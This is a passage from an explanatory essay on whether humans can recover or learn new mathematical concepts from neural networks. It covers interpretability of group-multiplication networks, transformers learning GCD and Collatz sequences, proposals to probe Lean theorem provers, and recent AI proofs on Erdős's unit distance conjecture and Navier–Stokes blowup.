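In both cases, the researchers studied how the inputs affect the output without examining the network's internal calculation. Other researchers have tried to work out the whole calculation in networks that seemed small enough to make this feasible.

The networks learn to combine the elements of a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set and obeys a few simple rules. One example is S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, where combining two permutations means doing one after the other. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 ordered pairs to combine. The network for S₅ receives two permutations as arbitrary symbols, has a single hidden layer, and outputs a score for each possible answer.

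Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that such a network multiplies matrices. For any group, mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Such an assignment is called a representation. On this account, the network turns the inputs a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

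score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when c is the right answer. Addition on a clock face is a special case, where the matrices are rotations. Adding 5 and 9 hours means rotating by 5/12 and then 9/12 of a turn. The right answer is 2 because rotating back by 2/12 of a turn returns to the starting position.

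In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When they discarded the other 15.2%, the loss on unseen examples fell by 70%, which suggests that the discarded part was mostly noise. They knew of no earlier publication of this algorithm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron tests one simple fact, such as whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 1 to place 5. Suppose the permutation that acts first moves this object to place k, and the other moves whatever is in place j to place 5. The combination moves the object from 1 to 5 exactly when j = k. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracts the value for j from the value for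 k, which gives zero only if they match. Twenty-five neurons like this, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any permutation. The set of permutations that move 1 to 5 is a coset, hence the title.

The neuron then replaces any negative total with zero, so −2 becomes indistinguishable from a match. Extra neurons with the signs reversed make up for this. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that the networks would work better if the neurons took the absolute value instead, although the networks hadn't been trained that way. When they made this change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, an improvement that the matrix account doesn't predict.

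Stander and colleagues found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is 1 or −1. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix explanation fits their own explanation equally well.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both earlier teams had found real patterns but missed how they were connected. In their account, the network uses matrices that permute a small fixed set of vectors, which for S₅ can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Neurons that work this way show the patterns both teams reported.

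Wu and colleagues compared the coset account with their own by testing how much each could prove about a network's accuracy. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. They wrote a program for each account and ran both on 100 networks. The program for their own account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and many of these turned out to work differently from how the account describes. The program for the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network.

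A failed guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, since the program may be too conservative. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and got effects in the same direction as before. Intervening on a network can therefore seem to confirm a wrong explanation. The same problem applies to the chess work, where amplifying a concept vector improved AlphaZero's play but did not show what the vector represents.

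*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) cites a claim that networks trained on clock-style addition all converge on one algorithm, an approximation of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders after division by several different numbers. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents the matrix algorithm as what trained networks do. It lists the question of which representations a network will learn as an open problem.

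Cosets and matrices of this kind have been standard mathematics for generations. The algorithms that combine them may be new, but they are of little use to a mathematician, who can combine two permutations by following where each object goes.

### Looking for the concepts a student would learn

Someone who studies a group's combinations would soon notice general facts about the group. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks pick up three of them: the identity (the element that changes nothing), commutativity (whether a combined with b equals b combined with a), and subgroups (smaller groups inside the larger one).

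The evidence for commutativity was weak but positive. During training on clock-style addition, the networks began giving the same answer to a + b and b + a before they gave the same answer to other pairs with equal sums. When the researchers left one number out of training, the answers for the two orders still matched more often than independent guesses would. Some of this may come from the design of the transformers, which represent a number in much the same way whether it comes first or second.

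Subgroups gave the clearest result. Linear probes could often detect whether both inputs belonged to a certain subgroup, although the training data contained no mention of subgroups. They did much worse with random sets of the same size. But the result varied between runs, even when the networks were equally accurate. Transformers that took more than 100 passes through the data to learn S₅ showed traces of its largest proper subgroup, but those that learned it within 20 to 50 passes showed none.

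The networks showed no sign of having learned the identity element. They were no better at combinations involving it than at others, and could not apply it to unseen elements. One explanation is that the identity isn't worth learning, since only 239 of the 14,400 combinations in S₅ involve it. The test with unseen elements may also have been unfair. A person can combine an unknown symbol with the identity by copying the symbol into the answer, but a network that treats input and output symbols as separate lists has to learn which ones correspond. It has had little or no chance to learn this for an unseen element.

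The main limitation, as Kvinge and colleagues point out, is that they knew what to look for. Their tests could not have found a concept that mathematicians lack. They mention similar work on existing concepts, in which a network trained to classify quivers (a kind of directed graph) grouped its examples much as mathematicians do. *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, by Kvinge, Coda and colleagues, found that language models contain information about which numbers divide the inputs, but the mathematical structure it found tended to be patchy and was not robust.

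### Divisors and Collatz sequences

François Charton has shown that we can sometimes describe what a network does without looking inside it. In *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), he trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers, such as 4 for 8 and 12.

With numbers up to a million in ordinary base 10, a transformer gave the correct greatest common divisor 84.7% of the time, but it got only 13 of the possible answers from 1 to 100 right. Always answering 1 would be correct about 61% of the time, because that share of random pairs has no other common divisor.

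Charton found that the transformer recognises only certain divisors and outputs the largest of these that divides both numbers. In base 10, the divisors it recognises are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, multiplied by 1, 5 or 25. It outputs 5 when the right answer is 15, and 1 when the right answer is 7. The chance that two random numbers have greatest common divisor k is 6/(π²k²). Adding this up over the recognised divisors gives about 84%, which explains the transformer's accuracy.

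Every number on the list is a product of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10, because the last few digits of a number are enough to check whether it is divisible by such a product. In base 2, the transformer counts the zeros at the end of each number. It did not learn Euclid's algorithm, an efficient method known for over two thousand years.

With more training, some transformers suddenly learned other divisors. One that worked in base 1000 made no visible progress for about 100 rounds of training, then within five rounds its accuracy on pairs with the answer 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. When Charton included more small numbers and more large divisors in the training data, the best transformer got 91 of the answers from 1 to 100 right and still followed the rule. When he made all the answers equally common, the rule held only partly.

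Charton (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found a similar pattern with Collatz sequences. In these sequences, an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd number n by (3n + 1)/2. Nobody has proved that every starting number eventually leads to 1. The transformers had to directly predict a number many steps later in the sequence. Their accuracy was 99.7% when numbers were written in base 24 or 32, but only 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3.

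In every base, the transformers learned one class of numbers at a time, where the numbers in a class share their last few binary digits. They were nearly perfect on the classes they had learned and less than 1% accurate on all other numbers. The last few binary digits determine how many steps of each kind come next. For example, 7 is 111 in binary, and the three 1s at the end mean three upward steps in a row, from 7 to 11 to 17 to 26. The transformers probably did well in bases 24 and 32 because a number's final digit in those bases determines its last few binary digits, which isn't true in base 3 or 11.

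Mathematicians already knew this property of Collatz sequences, and it brings them no closer to proving the Collatz conjecture. Charton hopes instead that well-understood problems like this will help explain language models.

### Results without recovered concepts

Has anyone done better since the knot theorem? *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses how physicists and mathematicians can get conjectures from trained networks. The lectures describe some earlier successes in string theory, including conjectured formulas, but their striking example from pure mathematics is still DeepMind's work of 2021. There seems to be no well-known case from 2025 or 2026 in which people found a new mathematical statement by interpreting a network, though a result in a specialised field could easily have escaped wider notice. (Systems that write full proofs are a different matter,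 since nobody has to look inside them to get the result.)

In mathematics, networks have therefore helped produce new results, but researchers have not clearly recovered a non-human concept from one. The natural slope was new, and anyone who can divide complex numbers can learn to calculate it, but people came up with it. Researchers recovered parts of the small networks' internal calculations, but those parts were familiar. Chess differs slightly, because Schut and colleagues extracted directions from inside AlphaZero that may represent something new, though they can't say exactly what the directions mean.

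The group networks suggest how hard it would be to establish what one of AlphaZero's concept vectors represents. Researchers studying the group networks could test every possible input, understood the task completely and had only one hidden layer to explain, yet three teams published three different accounts. AlphaZero's network has about 20 layers, and nobody could list all the positions in chess. A confident description would need much stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of a few prototypes.

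Mathematicians, however, can benefit from a network without interpreting it correctly. The inequality for knots is true whether or not the network calculated anything like the natural slope, because the proof doesn't rely on the network. A grandmaster who takes the wrong lesson from AlphaZero's moves has no proof to check it against, and may discover the mistake only by losing games.

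## Applying the chess method to systems that prove theorems

The chess method needs a search, because it compares the line a program prefers with lines it examined and rejected. The networks that learned about knots and groups don't search, but many systems that prove theorems do. One of these is AlphaProof (Google DeepMind, 2024). Together with a second system, it matched a silver medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving four of the six problems. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a much smaller prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's.

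### How a prover works

The prover works inside Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step. Lean tracks the proof state, which lists the goals still to prove and the assumptions available for each. The prover proposes a step, called a tactic, such as "use induction" or "split into cases". Lean either rejects the tactic or replaces the current goal with new ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

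The company Harmonic built a stronger prover called Aristotle. *Aristotle* (Harmonic team, 2025) illustrates the prover's search with a small fact of logic: if p is true and either q or r is true, then either p and q are both true or p and r are. The prover splits the assumption "q or r" into two cases, which creates two goals that it can work on separately. To prove a goal, the prover needs only one tactic that works, but it must prove every goal that tactic creates. This resembles a two-player game in which the prover picks a tactic and an opponent picks the hardest of the resulting goals. Aristotle searches in much the same way, trying the most promising tactic and then the least promising goal that tactic creates.

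Like AlphaZero, NanoProof uses a single network to produce a policy and a value. The policy writes tactics as text, and the value estimates how many more steps the longest branch of the proof will need. A finished proof earns a reward of −d, where d is the number of steps on its longest branch. The system stores the proofs it finds, trains on them and tries more theorems. It spends less time on theorems it proves every time or has never proved, which lets it concentrate on those at the edge of its ability.

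AlphaZero could start from random play, but a random string of text is almost never a valid tactic. NanoProof's network therefore trained first on 10 billion tokens of text, mostly about mathematics, and then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs. It then began learning from its own proofs of about 97,000 theorems that software had translated into Lean. The final version proved 50.8% of the problems in a standard test set of olympiad and undergraduate mathematics, with 16 attempts at each.

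Aristotle starts from a large language model. It writes an informal proof, breaks it into smaller results called lemmas, and searches for a Lean proof of each. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, which is gold-medal level. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Aristotle left gaps when asked to formalise two research papers, and that its own system filled them.

### Translating the procedure

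Nobody appears to have published an attempt to apply the chess method to a prover, so this translation is a proposal.

| In chess | In a prover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred line | Branch that ends in a proof | Many proofs may be equally good |
| Rejected line | Branch that the search abandoned | It might have worked with more time |
| Puzzle that shows the concept | Theorem whose proof shows the concept | The same step can be written in many ways |
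| Student: an earlier checkpoint | An earlier checkpoint | It has already learned from human proofs |
| AlphaZero's games and human games | Machine proofs and human proofs | They cover different theorems in different styles |

Take the theorem that n² + n is even for every natural number n. The search might try four first steps:

| First step | What is left to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction | 0² + 0 is even; (m + 1)² + (m + 1) is even, assuming that m² + m is even | Proof of depth 3 |
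| Treat even and odd n separately | (2k)² + 2k is even; (2k + 1)² + (2k + 1) is even | Proof of depth 3 |
| Treat n = 0 and n = m + 1 separately | 0² + 0 is even; (m + 1)² + (m + 1) is even | Proof of depth 4 |
| Show that n² and n are both even | n² is even; n is even | No proof, because both are false for n = 1 |

After induction, the prover can rewrite (m + 1)² + (m + 1) as (m² + m) + 2(m + 1), then finish by observing that both parts are even. The third approach has no assumption about m² + m to use, so the prover still has to separate even from odd numbers, which takes an extra step. (The depths depend on how much each tactic does. Lean has powerful tactics that could shorten all of these proofs.)

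If the search chooses the proof by induction, we learn nothing from comparing it with the even-and-odd proof, because the two are equally deep and the choice between them is arbitrary. Schut and colleagues' rule for excluding similar lines would remove this pair.

Comparing induction with the fourth approach is misleading. Lean accepts the fourth approach's first step, because two even numbers have an even sum, but that step leads to false goals. A direction that only measured whether a goal looks provable would therefore separate the two branches perfectly. A chess vector that tracks the network's evaluation has the same problem. Aristotle's search offers a partial remedy because it also tries to prove the opposite of each goal, so researchers could discard any branch it refutes.

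The third approach is the most useful one to compare with induction. Both give the same goal for zero, so the comparison can leave it out. Their other goals differ only in whether they assume that m² + m is even. A vector that separates those goals must reflect that assumption or what it makes possible, much as the plan in the bishop puzzle depended on one pawn.

Many vectors would fit a single comparison, so researchers would add more branches and look for other theorems where the same vector scores the successful branch higher. Two theorems likely to serve as prototypes are that 7ⁿ − 1 is always divisible by 6 and that the first n odd numbers add up to n². They would train an earlier checkpoint on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest.

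Mathematics has an advantage over chess because a student prover could get credit for any valid proof it finds within a fixed amount of search. In chess, the student network and the grandmasters got credit only for matching AlphaZero's move. Researchers could still measure how often student and teacher choose the same step if they count two tactics as the same whenever they lead to the same goals, as Aristotle's search already does.

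The last stage should reject this concept, because people have used induction for centuries. If its novelty score were high enough to pass, the score would be faulty. Researchers should test the method on familiar concepts like this one before searching for unfamiliar ones, as they did in chess.

### Where the parts break

A line of play is a sequence of positions, so Schut and colleagues could compare two lines depth by depth. But a proof branches, so one side of a comparison may have two open goals while the other has five. One solution is to compare the hardest goal on each side, as rated by the network's value estimate. If researchers choose these goals before solving for the vector, the optimization problem remains convex.

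Successful branches also contain unnecessary steps. In one NanoProof training run, Kripner and Straka's software could remove redundant steps from 59% of the proofs that had more than one step. Researchers should simplify the proofs before comparing them, so that the vector doesn't have to fit these steps.

An abandoned branch is harder to interpret in a proof search than in chess. A chess game has to end, and a program can usually estimate a position reasonably well by looking a few moves ahead, but a proof can be any length, and no general procedure can determine how long to search before concluding that none exists. The Harmonic team train Aristotle's value function on goals that it refuted and on goals that it failed to prove "after significant effort", but some of the unproved goals are presumably provable. A vector based on such failures might represent approaches as bad when they are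 only slow.

Some provers have no abandoned branches to study. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes recent provers that sometimes replace explicit search with reasoning inside the model. Others write a whole proof, check it and revise it. Researchers could compare successful and failed attempts at the same theorem, but two complete attempts may have almost nothing in common, so it would be hard to attribute a difference between them to one concept.

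The novelty score requires human proofs. Mathlib has plenty, and Kripner and Straka converted 92,927 of them into trees of small steps. But Mathlib is a library of general results, while NanoProof trains on problems, so a direction could look new only because it relates to contest inequalities. Comparing human and machine proofs of the same theorems would avoid this. Even then, a Lean proof records the steps the software needs and may leave out the idea a mathematician would explain.

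Access to the networks is a practical obstacle. Google DeepMind released neither data nor runnable code for AlphaProof, according to Kripner and Straka. Harmonic lets people use Aristotle, but this doesn't give them access to its activations. NanoProof's weights, data and training software are all public, so anyone could probe it, or retrain it and save as many checkpoints as they need. It can't solve Olympiad problems, so it is unlikely to have learned any mathematics that people don't know, but for now it would be a good place to test the method. Several stronger provers also have public weights, but no public training data or software for recreating earlier versions.

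### Learning from human text

Unlike AlphaZero, most provers learn from human work before they prove anything, and NanoProof keeps some human proofs in its training data even while it learns from its own proofs. Does this make provers less likely to develop non-human concepts?

There are good reasons to expect a prover to keep using human concepts. A network that already represents induction, parity and prime numbers has little need to develop substitutes. It also practises on theorems that people thought worth stating, in terms that people defined. Aristotle writes comments in ordinary language between its steps. The Harmonic team had to force it to do this early in training, but later the reward for finding proofs was enough to maintain the habit. If human language helps a prover find proofs, training will tend to preserve it.

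Aristotle's proof for one of the 2025 Olympiad problems shows what such a system may produce. The problem concerned lines through points in a triangle, and a typical solution uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides. This is obvious from a picture but awkward to prove in Lean. Aristotle instead used permutations that leave no object in its original place. Its developers call the proof "unlike most human proofs", but mathematicians have studied these permutations for centuries, so this is a new use of a known concept, like most of AlphaZero's ideas.

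On the other hand, learning human concepts first doesn't prevent anyone from going beyond them. Every mathematician who introduced a new concept had already learned existing ones. A network trained on far more mathematics than any person has read might also combine ideas from fields that no one person knows all of.

Training a prover on human text first could make a new concept easier to identify. In chess, Schut and colleagues had to estimate human knowledge from a sample of games. With a prover, researchers could save a checkpoint just before it starts learning from its own proofs. If a probe or concept vector worked on the final network but no similar one worked on the checkpoint, the prover probably learned the concept from its own search. The concept could still be one that people know but that was rare in the text. A shared vocabulary between the prover and people should also make the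 concept easier to explain.

Pretraining on human text probably makes non-human concepts rarer, but those that do develop easier to recognise and teach. The best test would be to train two similar provers, one with human text and one without, and see which develops more concepts that mathematicians can't identify.

Some provers learn without human text. The system in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) used almost no built-in knowledge of mathematics to guide its search. It learned from its own attempts on a large collection of problems and solved over 40% more new problems than a baseline prover with the same number of inference steps. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) describes Minimo, which is even closer to AlphaZero because it makes up its own conjectures and trains its language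 model only on what it has produced. It looks for conjectures it can only just prove. So far, systems of this type have found theorems in arithmetic and other elementary subjects.

Self-play may also be less effective in mathematics than in chess, where the rules determine who has won. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is worth proving, so a prover trained without human text could keep proving true but pointless statements indefinitely.

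### True proofs and useful concepts

A superhuman program can be systematically wrong. In 2022, researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won nearly all its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat it. Its best-known trick involves a large group of stones that forms a ring, which KataGo evaluates as safe until it is too late to save. People have learned the trick and beaten strong programs with it. Later versions of KataGo trained to resist such attacks did better, but tests published by 2024 showed that new attacking programs could still beat them. No complete fix appears to have been published since.

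A concept vector for "this group is safe" would contain the same error, which would be hard to notice because the program is right in almost every ordinary game.

A prover's network can be just as wrong about which goals are promising, but its mistakes lead to wasted time or a missed proof. The prover can't establish a false theorem unless the checking is faulty, which happens occasionally. Kripner and Straka found that the software connecting their prover to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they check each finished proof again separately. The statement to be proved can also be wrong. When Aristotle worked through several chapters of Terence Tao's analysis textbook in Lean, it found four exercises that were false as written.

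Lean can certify that a proof using a concept is correct, but not that the concept is useful. In its solution to another Olympiad problem, Aristotle defined the quantity f(k) = k√2/(2k − 1), which the problem doesn't mention, and used it throughout the argument. The proof is valid, but f may have no use elsewhere.

To test whether a concept vector is useful to a prover, researchers could remove its direction from the prover's activations and count how many theorems the prover can still prove with the same amount of search. A concept that helps a prover may still not help a person. For mathematics as a whole, Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a new concept should either help solve an open problem or open up new lines of research and be used often afterwards. It could take years to judge whether a concept meets this standard.

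### Does cheap search make concepts unnecessary?

A prover might also contain few concepts for people to learn. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) defines a concept as anything that changes how a search proceeds. An implicit concept changes which available steps the solver tries first, as AlphaZero's policy does, while an explicit concept adds a new kind of step.

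His main example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Someone who tries one arrangement after another learns very little from each failure. But each domino covers one light and one dark square, and the removed corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. Comparing colours is an explicit concept that replaces the search with one count.

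Asvin G. argues that people depend on such concepts because they are bad at computation. They can keep only a few things in mind and they make mistakes in long chains of reasoning, so they look for concepts that shorten the remaining search. A machine that can search easily might use more computation and fewer concepts. He points to the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. People reduced the problem to 1,482 cases, which a computer took over a thousand hours to check. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof because no person could read through and check all of it, but a machine would not have that reason to look for a better one.

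NanoProof's reward would allow this kind of proof because it penalises a proof's depth and not its total size. A proof that splits a problem into a thousand cases is penalised no more than one that splits it into two, if each case takes equally few steps, although a mathematician would see a huge difference between them.

If Asvin G. is right, the chess method would mostly find implicit concepts, since it looks for directions that distinguish promising steps from unpromising ones. He suggests that machines could develop explicit concepts by turning a network's implicit ones into definitions. But a direction that summarises thousands of small preferences may have no neat definition.

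The strongest reason to doubt him is that the time needed to find a proof grows exponentially with its length, according to an estimate by Barkeshli and colleagues. Suppose each extra step doubles the time. A machine a billion times faster than a person could then find proofs only about 30 steps longer in the same time, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. A new concept that shortens a proof from 100 steps to 50 would reduce the time by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about a million times more than the faster machine does. On this account, machines need abstractions as much as people do to prove deep theorems.

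A computer can easily settle the chessboard problem for the ordinary 8 × 8 board by exhaustive search, so it doesn't need the colours. But exhaustive search can't prove the same result for boards of every even size, because there are infinitely many to check. Asvin G. similarly argues that some problems can't be solved without new vocabulary. He also says that explicit concepts are easier to share and combine, which would matter to a group of machines too.

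He is less convincing when he says that current systems can't form new concepts while working on a single problem. Aristotle introduced f(k) while working on one problem, and can retrain its network on its failed attempts before trying again. Its definitions are explicit, though modest compared with the invention of graph theory.

Abstractions can also make the search harder, because each new definition adds options at every step. The best set of abstractions depends on a solver's memory and search speed, so a machine might end up with about as many concepts as we have, but different ones.

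### Human mathematics as a small part of what is possible

Barkeshli and colleagues picture all provable statements as a vast network, where each statement connects to those that follow from it. The network grows very quickly. Joining ten true statements in pairs with "and" gives roughly 100 new ones, joining those in pairs gives about 10,000, and doing it again gives about 100 million. All of these are true, but none is worth knowing. Human mathematics covers only a small part of the network, which leaves room for different concepts.

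*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the ribbon consists of mathematics that compresses well. People define a term, use it to define another, and so on, so that a short statement can stand for an enormous one. Similarly, a million takes seven digits to write instead of a million strokes. Aksenov and colleagues tested the idea on Mathlib and found that definitions stay about equally long however many layers of earlier definitions they rest on. But the length of a definition written entirely in basic symbols would grow exponentially with the number of layers. Barkeshli and colleagues, who share a co-author with this study, report that Mathlib's longest proof would expand from about 600 lines to 10¹⁰⁴ if written out this way.

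This is good evidence that human mathematics compresses well, but we would expect some exponential growth in any library built in layers. If every definition used three from the layer below, ten layers would expand by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Mathlib also contains only mathematics that people chose to write down, so it can't show how much of the rest would compress.

If good mathematics is whatever compresses well, whether a machine searching on its own finds non-human concepts depends on how many ways there are to compress it. If there is only one main way, the machine should arrive at concepts much like ours. If there are many, human mathematics may reflect accidents of history and of how our minds work, and a machine could build a different set of definitions that is just as efficient. Barkeshli and colleagues leave open whether there are "alien forms of mathematics" still to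 develop, but they expect even very fast machines to stay with mathematics that compresses well, because otherwise the proofs would be too long for any computer to write.

Researchers could begin to test this by giving a system like Aristotle, which writes its own lemmas and definitions, the same theorems with ten or a hundred times as much search. If Asvin G. is right, the system should introduce fewer definitions as the amount of search increases, but if Barkeshli and colleagues are right, it should need just as many once the theorems get harder.

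## What mathematicians have learned from machine proofs

In 2026, AI systems proved several results that mathematicians had wanted for decades. As far as is publicly known, nobody has extracted a concept from inside any of these systems, so the proofs are not evidence about recoverability. They are better evidence about learnability, because mathematicians have read them, or tried to, much as Go players study a program's moves, and some have used what they read.

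### A conjecture about distances

In May, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of n points in the plane.

Erdős used a square grid. From any point with whole-number coordinates, 16 moves of length √65 lead to another such point, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight moves. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √65, most points have 16 neighbours at distance 1. Larger grids allow more neighbours per point, but that number grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, the number of points in the grid. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that n points have at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs at distance 1, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that, for some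 fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how the construction works. The grid point (a, b) represents the complex number a + bi, so a step of length 1 is a number with absolute value 1, such as (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5. The construction replaces these numbers with larger systems, called number fields, which also contain roots such as √5 and √13. Each number in such a field has f versions (ignoring mirror images), just as a + b√2 has a second version, a − b√2. The construction collects numbers whose versions are all below a fixed size and plots one version of each in the plane. In the right kind of field, a number with absolute value 1 in one version has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a member of the collection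 therefore moves every version by only 1, and enough of the results stay within the size limit.

Suppose this gives n points, where n is at most 100^f, and at least ½ × 200^f unit distances. Then the number of unit distances is at least ½ × n^1.15, however large f becomes, because 200 is about 100^1.15. In the example that Alon and colleagues work out, the exponent is much closer to 1, at about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but this is still enough to refute the conjecture.

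The steps of length 1 come from factoring primes. In the example above, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). In a larger field, a prime can split into f pairs of factors, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations. These combinations, which are not always actual numbers, fall into h classes, and comparing two in the same class gives a number with absolute value 1. Some class must contain at least 2^f/h combinations. The construction therefore needs an infinite sequence of fields in which primes split and h doesn't grow too fast.

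All of these ideas were already known. The argument about classes resembles one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that suitable sequences of fields exist, and others had used them to design codes and pack spheres in high dimensions. The new step was to let f grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

Co-author Will Sawin explains why this was easy to miss. If you fix the field and let the size limit grow, as Erdős's grid does, every field gives essentially the same bound, so there is no sign that changing the field would help. Another co-author, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample using fields with bounded f. He had also thought of letting f grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic". Most people who worked on the problem had tried to prove the conjecture, whereas the model spent most of its written reasoning looking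 for a counterexample. The result resembles the way AlphaZero gave old chess concepts new priorities.

### What people did with the proof

OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knows the number theory involved, to check the proof, and he quickly decided it was correct. He and eight other mathematicians then published their own version, which is only a few pages long.

Sawin made the main simplification by allowing each prime factor to appear many times, so that one prime is enough. The model had used each factor at most once, so it needed many primes. For example, if h were 10^f, four primes used once would give 2^(4f)/10^f = 1.6^f steps of length 1. One prime whose factors can appear up to 15 times gives the same number, 16^f/10^f. Sawin then made the result much stronger in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). His exponent is 1.014114, while the exponent in the best upper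 bound is still 4/3, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026).

Sawin also examined whether the idea could be used in two related problems, one about the number of different distances between points and one about unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. He could improve the proof and explain where its idea would fail, which is good evidence that he had learned the idea and not only followed the proof well enough to confirm it.

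The checking in Lean is less complete. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line proof that assumes two older theorems. A separate team needed about 33,000 lines and relied on the same two theorems. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes an earlier attempt in which the software filled gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians learned something from the proof. They learned that number theory is more useful for such problems than they suspected, but they gained no powerful new geometric tool. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the co-authors could have found the counterexample themselves if someone had asked them to look for one and they had spent as long looking as they did studying the model's proof.

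Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how much an expert would need to be told to reconstruct it. If a hint of k bits lets the expert do so in time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hint could try all 2^k possibilities. A 3-bit hint therefore adds 8 to the total, and a 20-bit hint adds about a million. He suspects that the hints for the model's proof would be short, beginning with the advice to look for a counterexample. He thinks an earlier human proof about distinct distances would have needed many more hints, because it contained several surprising ideas. He admits that this is speculation. If he is right, the model's idea was easy to learn, and the hard part was thinking of trying it.

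### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid with velocity u and pressure p moves under an outside force f:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇·u = 0

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that some solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow "blow up" in three dimensions. Under some force that stays smooth, a solution's highest velocity grows without bound as time approaches 1. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether solutions can break down, and its rules allow an example with a smooth force. The theorem doesn't determine whether solutions can blow up without an outside force.

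The force has to be smooth because otherwise the problem would be trivial. In the much simpler equation x′ = −x + f, for example, we can choose x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, and calculate the force it needs, f = 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t). But this force becomes infinite too. The hard part is finding a velocity that becomes infinite while the force it needs stays finite.

Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, explain the first half of OpenAI's construction. It starts with a swirling flow that shrinks toward a point as it speeds up, keeping roughly the same shape. The force this flow needs has one part that is too large and another that fades quickly enough to be harmless. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), they add rapid pulses to the flow to cancel the large part. The pulses average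 to zero, but the equation multiplies the velocity by itself, and the squares don't average to zero. (The average of 1 and −1 is 0, but the average of their squares is 1.) The pulses therefore push steadily on the rest of the flow. Physicists have known about this effect since Osborne Reynolds studied turbulence in the 19th century. The difficulty is designing pulses that cancel the right amount everywhere.

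About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to produce the 166-page proof. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, which is 616,000 lines long according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians generally accept the proof as correct.

The agents followed a human research programme. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing solutions of this kind by hand for simpler fluid equations. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had used AI to extend their approach. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Buckmaster says he believes someone or something tipped OpenAI off about their method, and says the company offered to make him a co-author if he dropped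 Alpöge. OpenAI says it began its work after hearing rumours that two of the Clay problems had been solved, and denies using the pair's prompts or proofs.

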